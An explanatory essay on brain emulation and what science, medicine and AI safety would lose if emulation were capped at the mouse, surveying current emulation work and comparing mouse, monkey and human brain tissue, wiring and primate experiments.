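# What science and AI safety would lose if brain emulation stopped at the mouse

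## Brain emulation and what a stop at the mouse would forbid

Brain emulation is the attempt to run a brain on a computer. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, and use both to build a model whose parts act on one another as the original neurons did. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the field's founding roadmap in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the broadest survey since that roadmap, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

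The long-term goal of brain emulation is to emulate the human brain. But a working copy of a human or monkey brain might have experiences, so it is fair to ask whether the work should stop short of them, perhaps at the mouse. A *mouse cap* would permit emulations up to a whole mouse brain and forbid whole-brain emulations of monkeys, apes and humans. How much science, medicine and AI safety would lose under this rule depends first on what counts as an emulation.

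### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An *emulation* does so by reproducing the internal causal dynamics behind those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail.

The survey's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the stored memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience organisation, that large language models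 are "in a sense" brain simulators. On these definitions, the mouse cap would not restrict them.

The "chosen level of biological detail" is disputed, because researchers do not yet know whether a faithful model needs glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) or neuropeptides (slow chemical signals). *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the survey (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), defines a minimal brain emulation. It must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include diverse cell types, model each neuron as at least a single point, and run at the timescale of the spikes that neurons fire. Faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match the animal, is a separate matter, so an unfaithful emulation still counts as an emulation and the cap would forbid it.

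The definition of "whole brain" is also a convention. The threshold is 90% of the neurons in the full survey, and 95% of the neurons and of the volume in the web summary. The mouse neocortex holds about 8.6 million of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons, because most of the rest are in the cerebellum, and the human cortex likewise holds under a fifth of the total. Someone could therefore emulate an entire human cortex, the part central to many theories of consciousness, and stay well below either threshold. That would defeat the cap's purpose, so the rule considered here also covers a whole primate cortex emulated on its own. Models of a few cubic millimetres of human tissue remain legal.

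### The three capabilities

An emulation first needs recordings of neural activity. Microscopes can follow many neurons at once using fluorescent proteins that brighten when a neuron is active, but they record slowly. Electrodes catch every spike, but from far fewer cells. Modellers use these recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions.

The next step is to map the brain. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. This produces a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

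The last capability is computing the dynamics. The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single point whose voltage *V* obeys

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* *I*(*t*)

Input current *I* raises the voltage *V* (*R* is the cell's resistance), and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value *V*₀ over a time τ. When *V* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The connectome supplies *A*ᵢⱼ, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that it lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. A modeller has to measure these, take them from the literature, fit them or guess.

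Emulating larger brains requires more guesswork. Researchers can study dead tissue under a microscope for years, so with enough money and time they could map a whole mammalian brain. Recording every neuron in a living mammal runs into physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They propose structure-to-function inference, which means learning how wiring and molecules predict a neuron's behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure everything, then applying the rule to brains that nobody can record in full. Any mouse or human emulation would depend on this inference.

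### From worm to human

The worm, fish, fly, mouse and human brain sizes in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts for the two monkeys come from Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (2007), and the monkeys' brain volumes are calculated from their brain weights.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Neurons relative to mouse |
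|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | 1/230,000 |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 | 1/700 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 | 1/500 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | 1 |
| Marmoset | about 630 million | about 7,500 | 9 |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | about 84,000 | 90 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | 1,200 |

The worm is a reason to be cautious about brain emulation. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it. The best integrated model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in great detail and drives a simulated body in a realistic zigzag, but does little else. Part of the reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out some of the signals between neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons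 one at a time, measured the responses across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often travel in ways the connectome does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

The larval zebrafish has a transparent brain, so microscopes can record activity across roughly 80% of it, though often only about once a second. Maps of its wiring are catching up. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes a seven-day-old fish with more than 180,000 traced cell bodies and 30 million synapses, and with molecular labels on over 40,000 neurons that help distinguish excitatory cells from inhibitory ones. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, combines a whole-brain wiring map with recordings of the same fish's activity and behaviour. Efforts to infer function from structure have lacked such paired data in a vertebrate.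 Models lag behind the data. As of 2025, most covered a single circuit or predicted activity without using the wiring.

The fruit fly is furthest along, and it is also where the claims have run furthest ahead of the work. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model in 2024 from the connectome of an adult female fly, with more than 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by the rule

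*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* · *s*ⱼ · *A*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is +1 or −1 for an excitatory or inhibitory neuron and *W* is one constant for the whole brain. With that single free number the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. It is an impressive result for so crude a model, though the tests centred on feeding and grooming, and the simulated neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes virtual taste and touch to the brain model, reads a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons (the cells that carry commands from brain to body), and sends the result to movement controllers.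 The walking controllers imitate a real fly's gait and are slightly modified from NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers had already published. Learning and hormones are largely absent, and the visual input barely affects behaviour. The fly model comes close to the minimal emulation on coverage and wiring but falls short on cell types, since all its neurons are electrically identical. Shiu worked on the Eon fly, co-wrote the survey that defines the minimal emulation, and holds equity in the company.

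Two larger fly maps followed. The first, published in *Nature* on 8 June and covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. On 3 September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly, the largest brain map to date. Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the game Beat Saber, for instance, had memorized one track and made little use of its eyes.

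No comparable model of the mouse exists. The largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 0.2% of the brain. Recordings reach about a million neurons, roughly 1%. In its May 2026 summary, the Allen Institute's example of mouse modelling is a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. The newest mouse result, the Allen Institute's *Mapping the motor cortex*, is a coarser map. According to Liu Xia (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, a Chinese news report on the study, the team analysed 547 tracing experiments and found 16 subregions, each with its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. The map shows which regions connect to each other, but not the synapses that an emulation needs.

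Zanichelli and colleagues left marmosets and macaques out of their survey, but if a fly's nervous system was the largest complete brain map in September 2026, nobody had mapped a whole monkey brain. The largest human reconstruction covers about one cubic millimetre of the temporal lobe. It holds some 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the human brain in size, but these are simulations rather than emulations, because their neurons are simplified and there is no human wiring diagram to follow. The Allen Institute puts a human emulation a few decades off. The most advanced whole-brain models are a factor of 500 below what the cap would permit.

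### Why stop at the mouse

The moral case for a cap is that an emulation might suffer. If it reproduces the causes of an animal's behaviour, and pain is among those causes, then the emulation may be in pain too, and its owner can copy it, restart it and run it a thousand times. Whether computation alone can produce feeling is an open question in philosophy. Anyone who thinks feeling requires living tissue will not expect an emulation to suffer, but a cautious regulator cannot assume that view is right. The worry grows with closeness to humans, because humans are the only species whose suffering we know from experience, and because a human emulation could also dread its future or object to its confinement. People can be uneasy without settling the theory. Mineault reports public unease, and talk of torture, over virtual flies that he is sure are not conscious. A stop at the mouse would not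 remove the problem, since most people who work with mice believe that mice feel pain. It would allow the risk of suffering in emulated mice, much as laboratories accept harm to real ones, but not in emulated primates.

The mouse cap is a hypothetical rule. The best-known real proposals like it set limits by sentience, not species. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Read strictly, that would also stop mouse emulation. Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), asks for precautions in proportion to the risk wherever sentience is a realistic possibility, and wants regulation to stay ahead of the technology. His approach could put conditions on mouse emulation without permanently ruling out monkey emulation. The mouse cap is blunter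 than either proposal, but an inspector could apply it without a theory of consciousness.

### Running, building, mapping

A cap could be narrow or broad. A *running ban* would forbid only running emulations of brains larger than a mouse's. A laboratory could still map a macaque brain, estimate the properties of its cells and store the result as a file, but could not run it. A *building ban* would also outlaw the file. A *mapping ban* would forbid all of this and complete wiring maps of the larger brains as well.

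In practice a running ban rules out much of the same work as a building ban, because fitting a model means running it. Shiu's team set their model's one constant, *W*, by stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second and tuning it until a feeding neuron reached about 80% of its maximum rate. Without such trials, a stored human brain would be an untested guess. A running ban does preserve the maps and the option of lifting the rule later. It also leaves dangerous files in existence, which is the best argument for a building ban. A mapping ban would harm ordinary neuroscience the most, since a connectome is useful to people who never intend to emulate anything. From here on, "mouse cap" means the running ban. Rats, cats and dogs fall between the mouse and the primates, and how a real statute treated them would matter to their emulations, but the loss considered here is of primate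 emulations.

### Counting the loss

The *value lost* to the cap is what a primate or human emulation would add beyond the mouse emulation and the best *substitute*, meaning any other permitted method, such as work with live monkeys, patients, human tissue or coarse brain models. This is much less than everything a human emulation could teach, because most of the alternatives stay legal. For example, researchers can already use electrodes in a living macaque to measure how soon cells in its temporal lobe respond to a face, so that question adds nothing to the loss. But no electrode array comes close to showing how silencing one type of synapse would alter the firing of every neuron in the macaque's brain, and the result in a mouse may differ, so the cap could keep researchers from finding out.

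The method compares emulations that work, and a flawed human emulation would add less than a faithful one. The method also measures only knowledge, so a live monkey counts as a good substitute even though the experiment harms it. A reader who gives that harm great weight will judge the cap to be worse than they would from the subtraction alone.

The loss has to be assessed separately for basic neuroscience, medicine and AI safety. Basic neuroscience studies how perception, memory and decisions arise from circuits, and much of that may be common to all mammals. Psychiatrists and neurologists want a test bed for treatments, but their patients are human and report many of their symptoms in words. In AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems under control and in line with human interests, some people hope that AI built on the architecture of a human brain would be easier to align with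 human values. It is not obvious that a mouse emulation would help with that.

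## Tissue comparisons: what mouse, monkey and human brains share

A mouse emulation can replace a human one only as far as the two brains work alike. The most direct evidence of how alike they are comes from laboratories that took the same measurement in tissue from several species. Brain banks give these laboratories human tissue from people who have died, which keeps its RNA and is good for identifying cells. Surgeons supply small pieces of cortex that they remove to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. Neurons in these pieces stay alive long enough for researchers to record from them, so most of what biologists know about the electrical behaviour of single human neurons comes from the few areas that surgeons operate on, above all the temporal lobe.

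### Cell types

Biologists now sort neurons into types by their RNA. They extract nuclei from frozen tissue, measure the activity of thousands of genes in each one and group the nuclei with similar profiles. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex* (2019), Hodge, Bakken and colleagues did this for 15,928 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain, in eight people. They found 75 types: 24 of excitatory neurons, 45 of inhibitory neurons and 6 of other cells. They then aligned these with mouse cells from the visual cortex and a premotor area. Every major class had a counterpart in the other species, but the types within those classes matched less closely. The team could align 37 types or groups of types, and only seven of these matches paired a single human type with a single mouse type.

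Researchers can use such matches to predict what a human cell does before anyone has recorded from it. For example, one human cell type matched the mouse's chandelier cells, so it probably also contacts other neurons where their spikes begin.

The species differ more in gene activity and in proportions. Of 14,553 genes that mice and humans share, about two thirds differed more than tenfold in activity in at least one matched cell type. Serotonin receptors were the second most divergent gene family, and Hodge and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on mouse models of many psychiatric disorders. The neurons that carry signals from layer 5 of the cortex to regions below it make up about 20% of that layer's excitatory neurons in mice and under 1% in humans. This is probably because the human cortex is about 1,200 times as large as the mouse's, while the regions that these cells target are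 only about 60 times as large.

The human samples were nuclei from people aged 24 to 66, the mouse samples were whole cells from young laboratory animals, and the cortical areas did not correspond. The team corrected for some of these mismatches, which tend to make species look less alike. The agreement on major classes is therefore solid, but the figure for gene differences may be too high. In *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse*, Fang, Xia and colleagues (2022) instead imaged the RNA of 4,000 genes in intact slices. They also found the same layered arrangement of cells in both species, though human neurons had more contact with non-neuronal cells.

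Work on live monkeys stays legal under the cap, so it matters whether monkeys resemble humans more closely than mice do. Krienen, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Innovations present in the primate interneuron repertoire*, measured RNA in 188,776 interneurons, the mostly local cells that inhibit their neighbours, from humans, macaques, marmosets, mice and ferrets. When a gene was expressed differently in human and mouse interneurons, its expression in the two monkeys nearly always resembled that in humans, which makes macaques a good substitute for humans by this measure.

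The same study reported that about 30% of the interneurons in the marmoset and human striatum, a deep structure involved in movement and habit, belonged to a type that the team could not find in mice or ferrets. The type appeared to have evolved in primates, but four years later a group that included Krienen revised this. In *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons*, Corrigan, DeBerardine and colleagues (2024) found the type in developing pigs and ferrets, then searched a new atlas of four million mouse cells and found an altered form there too. Only 51 cells, or 1.4% of the mouse's striatal interneurons, still express the gene that marks the type in primates, and an earlier search through 140,000 adult mouse inhibitory neurons had missed them. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* reports the type in bats as well.

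The strength of a claim that mice lack a cell type thus depends on how many mouse cells researchers have searched. The same caution applies to *Morphoelectric and transcriptomic divergence of the layer 1 interneuron repertoire* (2023), a study of human surgical tissue that reports four groups of layer 1 interneurons with mouse relatives and some types with no match in layer 1 of the mouse.

Peculiarities of the mouse also explain some of the gap. In primates, interneurons make up a much larger share of neurons in association cortex than in sensory cortex (28.5% against 16% in humans). Ferrets show a similar contrast, but mice barely do (14.5% against 12.5%). Krienen and colleagues suggest that an ancestor of the laboratory mouse lost this contrast. If the law allowed ferret emulations, researchers could study it without emulating a primate.

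### Wiring

Wiring comparisons require electron microscopy, so the samples are smaller and the results harder to reconcile. In 2021 Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues compared 107 neurons from the macaque's primary visual cortex with 81 from the same layers in mice. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses, both excitatory and inhibitory, according to the University of Chicago. The team also trained artificial neural networks under a simulated energy budget, and the larger networks ended up with sparser connections. Larger brains may therefore have sparser wiring partly because their energy is limited.

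The size of this difference depends on age. In *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023) counted excitatory synapses per micrometre of dendrite in the upper layers of visual cortex. Mice had 2.1 at 105 days, while macaques had 2.4 at 75 days but only 0.9 at about eight years. Synapse density in a young macaque is about the same as in a mouse, and later falls by more than half. But each macaque age came from a single animal, so part of the drop could be individual variation.

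Results differ outside the visual cortex. Loomba and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, mapped about 1.6 million synapses in nine samples of cortex, five from mice, two from a macaque and two from people. They used human tissue from tumour operations rather than epilepsy operations, because years of epilepsy drugs might have altered the synapses. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, received about 12,000 synapses in mice and about 15,000 in humans. The balance of excitation and inhibition on these cells also differed little, although interneurons were about 2.5 times as common in the primates.

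The extra interneurons mostly inhibit one another. The kind that multiplied mainly targets other interneurons, and this selectivity was stronger in humans than in mice. Together these changes produce a network of interneurons acting on interneurons that is nearly absent in the mouse and about ten times as large in humans. Loomba and colleagues leave open whether this network consists of new cell types or more cells of the old ones.

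Macaque neurons have far fewer synapses than mouse neurons in one study, while primate neurons have slightly more in the other. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou et al., 2024) reviews evidence that could explain the conflict. Pyramidal neurons in the visual and frontal cortex are much alike in a mouse but differ sharply in a macaque. Mouse neurons have more synapses than those in the macaque's visual cortex and fewer than those in its dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A comparison of one area is therefore a poor guide to the rest. The contrast between areas may be the more important difference, since recent theories of working memory in primates rely on it.

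The behaviour of individual connections varies less. In mice, a pyramidal neuron's synapses onto one class of inhibitory cell weaken during repeated firing, while its synapses onto another class strengthen. Mean-Hwan Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in human surgical tissue in 2023. *Comparing mouse and human brains* (Wong, Chou and colleagues, 2023), a commentary on that work, calls the inhibitory circuits of the two species "strikingly similar". *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit* (Seeman, Campagnola and colleagues, 2018) reports simultaneous recordings from groups of neurons, which showed sparse connections among neighbouring excitatory cells in both species.

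*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes a mapped cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. The sample contains about 57,000 cells of all kinds and 150 million synapses, and its data fill 1.4 petabytes. The mouse reconstruction of similar volume has over seven times as many neurons but only three and a half times as many synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron compared with 9,400 in the human sample. These ratios are crude because the two projects used different software and the samples come from different brain areas. In the human tissue, the researchers also found a previously unrecognised class of neuron and a few axons that form dozens of synapses on a single target. Nobody can tell yet whether these are typical of people, since the tissue came from one patient with epilepsy.

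Cortical areas are more densely connected to each other in mice than in macaques. *The mouse cortical connectome*, a tracer study by Gămănuţ and colleagues, found 97% of the possible direct links between areas in mice. The figure for macaques is 66%. Macaques also have more visual areas than mice and a more regular layout within them, with alternating columns of cells that favour the left or right eye. But according to the review *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, both species process vision in a hierarchy with two main streams and have stronger connections between nearby areas than distant ones.

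### Dendrites

Human neurons are also larger than those of rodents, and size affects how signals combine. In a simple dendrite with no active channels, a steady voltage *V*(0) fades over a distance *x* as

*V*(*x*) = *V*(0) e^(−*x*/λ)

The length constant λ increases with the thickness of the dendrite and the resistance of its membrane. After one λ, 37% of the signal remains, and after two, 14%. Signals from the far end of a longer dendrite therefore reach the cell body weaker unless the neuron compensates, for instance with thicker branches or ion channels that amplify the signal.

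Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, found that human neurons do not fully compensate for the greater length of their dendrites. They placed electrodes on the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in human surgical tissue and in rats. The human dendrites were longer and had fewer ion channels for their area, and signals from their far ends had less effect on the cell body. This makes a human dendrite behave more like a set of separate units, each of which may do some of its own processing.

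The earlier comparison was with rats, so the group widened it to ten mammals, from shrews and mice to monkeys and humans. Harnett and colleagues (2021) report that in nine of the ten species, the conductance of two families of ion channels increases with neuron size by the same rule. Human neurons are the exception, with much lower conductances than their size predicts. Monkeys are closer to humans than mice are in most of the cell-type and wiring differences described above, but here they follow the same rule as mice, so experiments on macaques would not show what the lower human conductances do.

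Another study, *Of mice and men*, used digital patches of human and mouse cortex with the same radius to examine how dendrites affect networks. The upper layers of human cortex are about four and a half times as thick (1,070 against 235 micrometres), but the human patch held slightly fewer neurons (15,124 against 17,101). Its pyramidal cells still formed more strongly connected groups, because their dendrites reach further and branch differently. The model counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within two micrometres of a dendrite. Many such near-contacts are not synapses, so the result describes connections the anatomy allows, many of which may not exist in living tissue.

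### The dispute over prefrontal cortex

The largest proposed difference involves whole areas of cortex. Anatomists call an area *granular* if its layer 4 contains many small, densely packed neurons. Much of the front of a primate's frontal lobe is granular, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but the frontal areas of rats and mice have no such layer.

*Do Rats Have Prefrontal Cortex?* (Todd Preuss, 1995) and *Evolution of Prefrontal Cortex* (Preuss and Steven Wise, 2022) argue that the granular prefrontal areas arose in primates. On this account, the frontal areas of a mouse correspond to older parts of the primate frontal lobe, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. If so, no area of the mouse brain shares an evolutionary origin with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

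The opposing view goes back to 1948, when Jerzy Rose and Clinton Woolsey defined prefrontal cortex by its input from one part of the thalamus, the mediodorsal nucleus. Rodents have a region that fits. In *Do Rats Have a Prefrontal Cortex?* (2003), Harry Uylings, Henk Groenewegen and Bryan Kolb also considered the region's other connections, its chemistry and the effects of damaging it, and concluded that rats do have a prefrontal cortex, though a less differentiated one. Preuss had already objected to the thalamic criterion. In primates the mediodorsal nucleus also projects to the older, agranular areas, so input from it cannot show that a rodent region corresponds to a granular one.

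Newer measurements mostly support Preuss and Wise's view of the anatomy. *Comparing mouse and human cingulate cortex organization using functional connectivity* (van Hout, van Heukelum and colleagues, 2024) used brain imaging to compare which regions are active together. The cingulate cortex had a similar overall plan in both species, but in humans it also had links to prefrontal areas that the mouse lacks. Interneuron data also support their view. Krienen and colleagues compared prefrontal with visual cortex and counted the genes whose activity differed more than threefold within the same interneuron type. The median was 55 genes in marmosets and 12.5 in mice, so the mouse's frontal cortex is much less specialised.

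The dispute is partly about what "the same" means. Preuss and Wise ask which areas descend from a common ancestral area, while many of their opponents care more about what an area does. For an emulation, function is the more relevant test. If a mouse's frontal cortex holds information over a delay by the same mechanism as a monkey's, a mouse emulation could explain that mechanism even if the two areas do not share an ancestor. But it could not show how a dozen specialised prefrontal areas divide the work, because the mouse does not have them. Finding out how much behaviour depends on these areas would take experiments on living animals and people.

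### The hypothalamus and brainstem

The hypothalamus and brainstem differ much less between mice and humans. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, sleep, temperature and sexual behaviour, and the brainstem controls breathing and arousal. Some of the best evidence is genetic. Mice without leptin, a hormone that signals the body's fat reserves to the hypothalamus, eat without restraint and become obese, and so do the rare children born without it. Mice that cannot make orexin, a signalling molecule made by a small group of hypothalamic neurons, develop narcolepsy. People with the most common form of narcolepsy have lost most of their orexin-producing neurons.

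RNA surveys support this. John Tadross and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Spatio-Cellular Map of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025), sequenced more than 400,000 human cells and compared them with mouse data. They found that most neuronal types correspond well, but a group of neurons that suppresses appetite differs between the species, as do the levels of several receptors that obesity drugs target.

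The brainstem's chemical systems are also conserved. In both mice and humans, small clusters of brainstem neurons supply most of the brain with serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. But the effects of these chemicals depend on the cells that receive them, and Hodge and colleagues found that the cortex's serotonin receptors are among the parts of the system that differ most between the two species. A mouse emulation might therefore reproduce how serotonin is released in humans but still mispredict its effects in the human cortex.

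Even very old brain structures can change. Krienen and colleagues expected the striatum to be highly conserved, because even the lamprey, whose line split from ours over 500 million years ago, has a recognisable version of the circuits that include it. But they found one of the largest changes in cell proportions there. The hypothalamus is still the region where a mouse emulation would be most informative about people, which matters for some AI safety proposals that draw on that region.

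### Sorting the differences

These differences affect the case for a cap in different ways, depending on how a modeller would have to change a mouse emulation to remove them. Some are differences of *scale*, which would require more neurons, more areas or longer distances, but no new kind of part. Others are differences of *settings*, such as the proportion of a cell type or the density of an ion channel, which a modeller could change in a model the size of a mouse brain. The rest involve parts with *no counterpart* in the mouse.

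| Feature | Mouse | Primate | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 70 million | about 86 billion (human) | Scale |
| Direct links between cortical areas, out of those possible | 97% | 66% (macaque) | Scale |
| Synapses per pyramidal neuron | about 12,000 | about 15,000 (human) | Settings |
| Striatal interneurons of the supposed "primate" class | about 6%, in altered form | about 30% (marmoset, human) | Settings |
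| Serotonin receptors in matched cortical cells | different pattern | different pattern (human) | Settings |
| Ion channels in layer 5 neurons | follow the common rule | below the rule (human) | Settings |
| Interneuron-to-interneuron network | nearly absent | about ten times as large (human) | Settings or no counterpart |
| Granular prefrontal areas | absent | present | No counterpart, if Preuss and Wise are right |

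A mouse brain does not show how to build a larger one. The human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate with a brain of that size, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. But a modeller who multiplied a mouse cortex by a thousand would still have to decide how many areas to create and which connections to leave out. The result would not match any animal, so nobody could check it against one. It would also not reproduce the causal workings of any actual brain. That means it would not be an emulation, and a cap on emulation at the mouse would not forbid it.

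Settings are easier to change, provided that someone has measured the human values. Some settings also require a more detailed model than the minimal emulation. A neuron modelled as a single point has no dendrites, so it cannot have the semi-independent compartments that Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found. To represent them, a modeller would have to divide each neuron into many connected segments and calculate the voltage in each.

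The list of brain parts with no known mouse counterpart has been getting shorter. The striatal interneurons came off it in 2024, after biologists examined more mouse cells and found them. The interneuron network would come off too if it turned out to contain only familiar cell types. The prefrontal areas are more likely to stay on it, because biologists have already examined the mouse's entire frontal cortex under the microscope and there is no granular area left to find.

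### From a difference to a loss

A tissue difference adds to the value lost only if it changes what the brain does. Hodge and colleagues write that the gene differences are "certain to cause many differences in human cortical circuit function", but they measured RNA, not function. Brains can compensate for a change in one part with a change in another. Pyramidal neurons in human cortex have nearly the same balance of excitation and inhibition as those in mouse cortex, despite the extra interneurons. In the nine species that follow the common rule, the change in ion channels partly offsets the effect of larger cells.

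The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Silence for thought* (2022) suggests that the interneuron network could lengthen working memory, because in theoretical models, interneurons that silence one another let a trace of recent events last longer. Nobody has shown this in a human brain. Researchers could legally test the idea in a mouse emulation by strengthening the connections between interneurons tenfold and checking whether activity outlasts the stimulus. If it did, that would show that stronger connections are enough to produce the effect. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the network might only work together with human dendrites or prefrontal areas.

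Where a difference between species does change function, stopping at the mouse loses only what methods that remain legal can't reveal. All the human results above came from post-mortem tissue, operations and scans, without emulation. The loss is therefore close to zero for questions about which cells the human cortex contains and how neighbouring cells connect.

These substitutes are weakest where a local difference has effects across the whole brain. A surgical slice has lost its long-range connections, so a model of it needs invented inputs to replace them. Surgeons rarely remove healthy tissue from the human brainstem or thalamus, so the electrical properties of many human cells remain guesses. RNA from donors covers those regions, but it shows which channel genes are active, not how much current the channels carry. A live macaque has an intact brain and many of the primate features, including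 granular prefrontal areas, so it is the best substitute for much of what the mouse lacks.

The strongest case for a loss would be a trait that humans do not share with monkeys and whose effects depend on many brain areas acting together. The unusual ion channels of human layer 5 neurons come closest. These cells carry much of the cortex's output, so a small change in how each one combines its inputs could alter activity throughout the brain, or other changes could cancel it out. Researchers cannot tell which happens from slice recordings, and macaque neurons lack the property. They could give the neurons in a mouse emulation human channel properties and track the effects, but only through the mouse's brain areas and connections.

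## Experiments on functions that mice lack or barely have

A mouse emulation with human ion channels still could not speak or pick up a coin between finger and thumb. Researchers can learn what the brain parts that differ between species do only by recording from a working brain, or disturbing it, during a task that depends on those parts. Most of the decisive experiments on sharp vision, memory for rules, control of single fingers and language used monkeys or human patients.

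### Sharp vision

Primates see fine detail with the *fovea*, a small pit in the retina dense with light-sensitive cells, and move their eyes several times a second to aim it. Mice have no fovea. They can tell stripes from plain grey only up to about 0.5 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one dark and one light stripe. The limit for macaques and people is 30 or more.

Most signals from the fovea pass through the parvocellular layers of the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. In 1991 William Merigan and colleagues injected a toxin that kills neurons into these layers in macaques trained to report fine stripes. Acuity fell several-fold in the part of the visual field the lesion covered. Lesions of the neighbouring magnocellular layers, which carry faster and coarser signals, had left acuity intact.

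Mice lack these separate layers but have relatives of the retinal cells that supply them. Hahn and colleagues compared retinas across 17 species in 2023. The cells responsible for sharp vision make up over 80% of the human retina's output neurons, while their mouse relatives make up about 2% of the mouse's, and each of these pools light from a large area. Much of the difference is therefore in parameters such as how common the cells are and how large an area each one covers, and researchers can measure the human values in donated eyes.

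Another experiment relied on the monkeys' ability to hold their gaze still. In 1985 Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone placed two stimuli, only one of which excited the neuron they were recording, in the region of the visual field to which it responds. When a monkey attended to the other stimulus without moving its eyes, the neuron's response to the exciting one dropped sharply. The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primates* calls this work a milestone in the emergence of cognitive neuroscience. Mice have a simpler form of this ability to direct attention. Lupeng Wang and Richard Krauzlis reported in 2018 that mice detect a change better where a cue has led them to expect it. A mouse emulation could show how attention alters a neuron's response, but not how a brain combines attention with a fovea, which mice lack.

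### Memory and rules

In the classic test of prefrontal memory, a monkey stares at a central spot while a light flashes briefly to one side. After a delay of up to six seconds, the monkey must look where the light was. In 1989, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic recorded from 288 neurons during this task, in and around the principal sulcus, a groove in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Of these, 87 changed their firing during the delay, and in 79% of those 87 the change depended on the remembered direction. Four years later, the same group damaged this region on one side of the brain. The monkeys could still look at visible lights, but they made errors when they had to remember a light on the opposite side.

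In *Dissociable components of rule-guided behavior* (2009), Mark Buckley and colleagues tested how macaques follow rules. The monkeys matched pictures by colour or shape, and the rule changed without warning. The team damaged five different frontal regions in separate groups of animals. Only damage to the principal sulcus impaired memory for the current rule, and only damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, impaired the ability to update quickly after a reward. Damage to the anterior cingulate sulcus made the monkeys worse at using the results of their recent choices. The study's central comparison can't be repeated in mice because they have no granular prefrontal areas.

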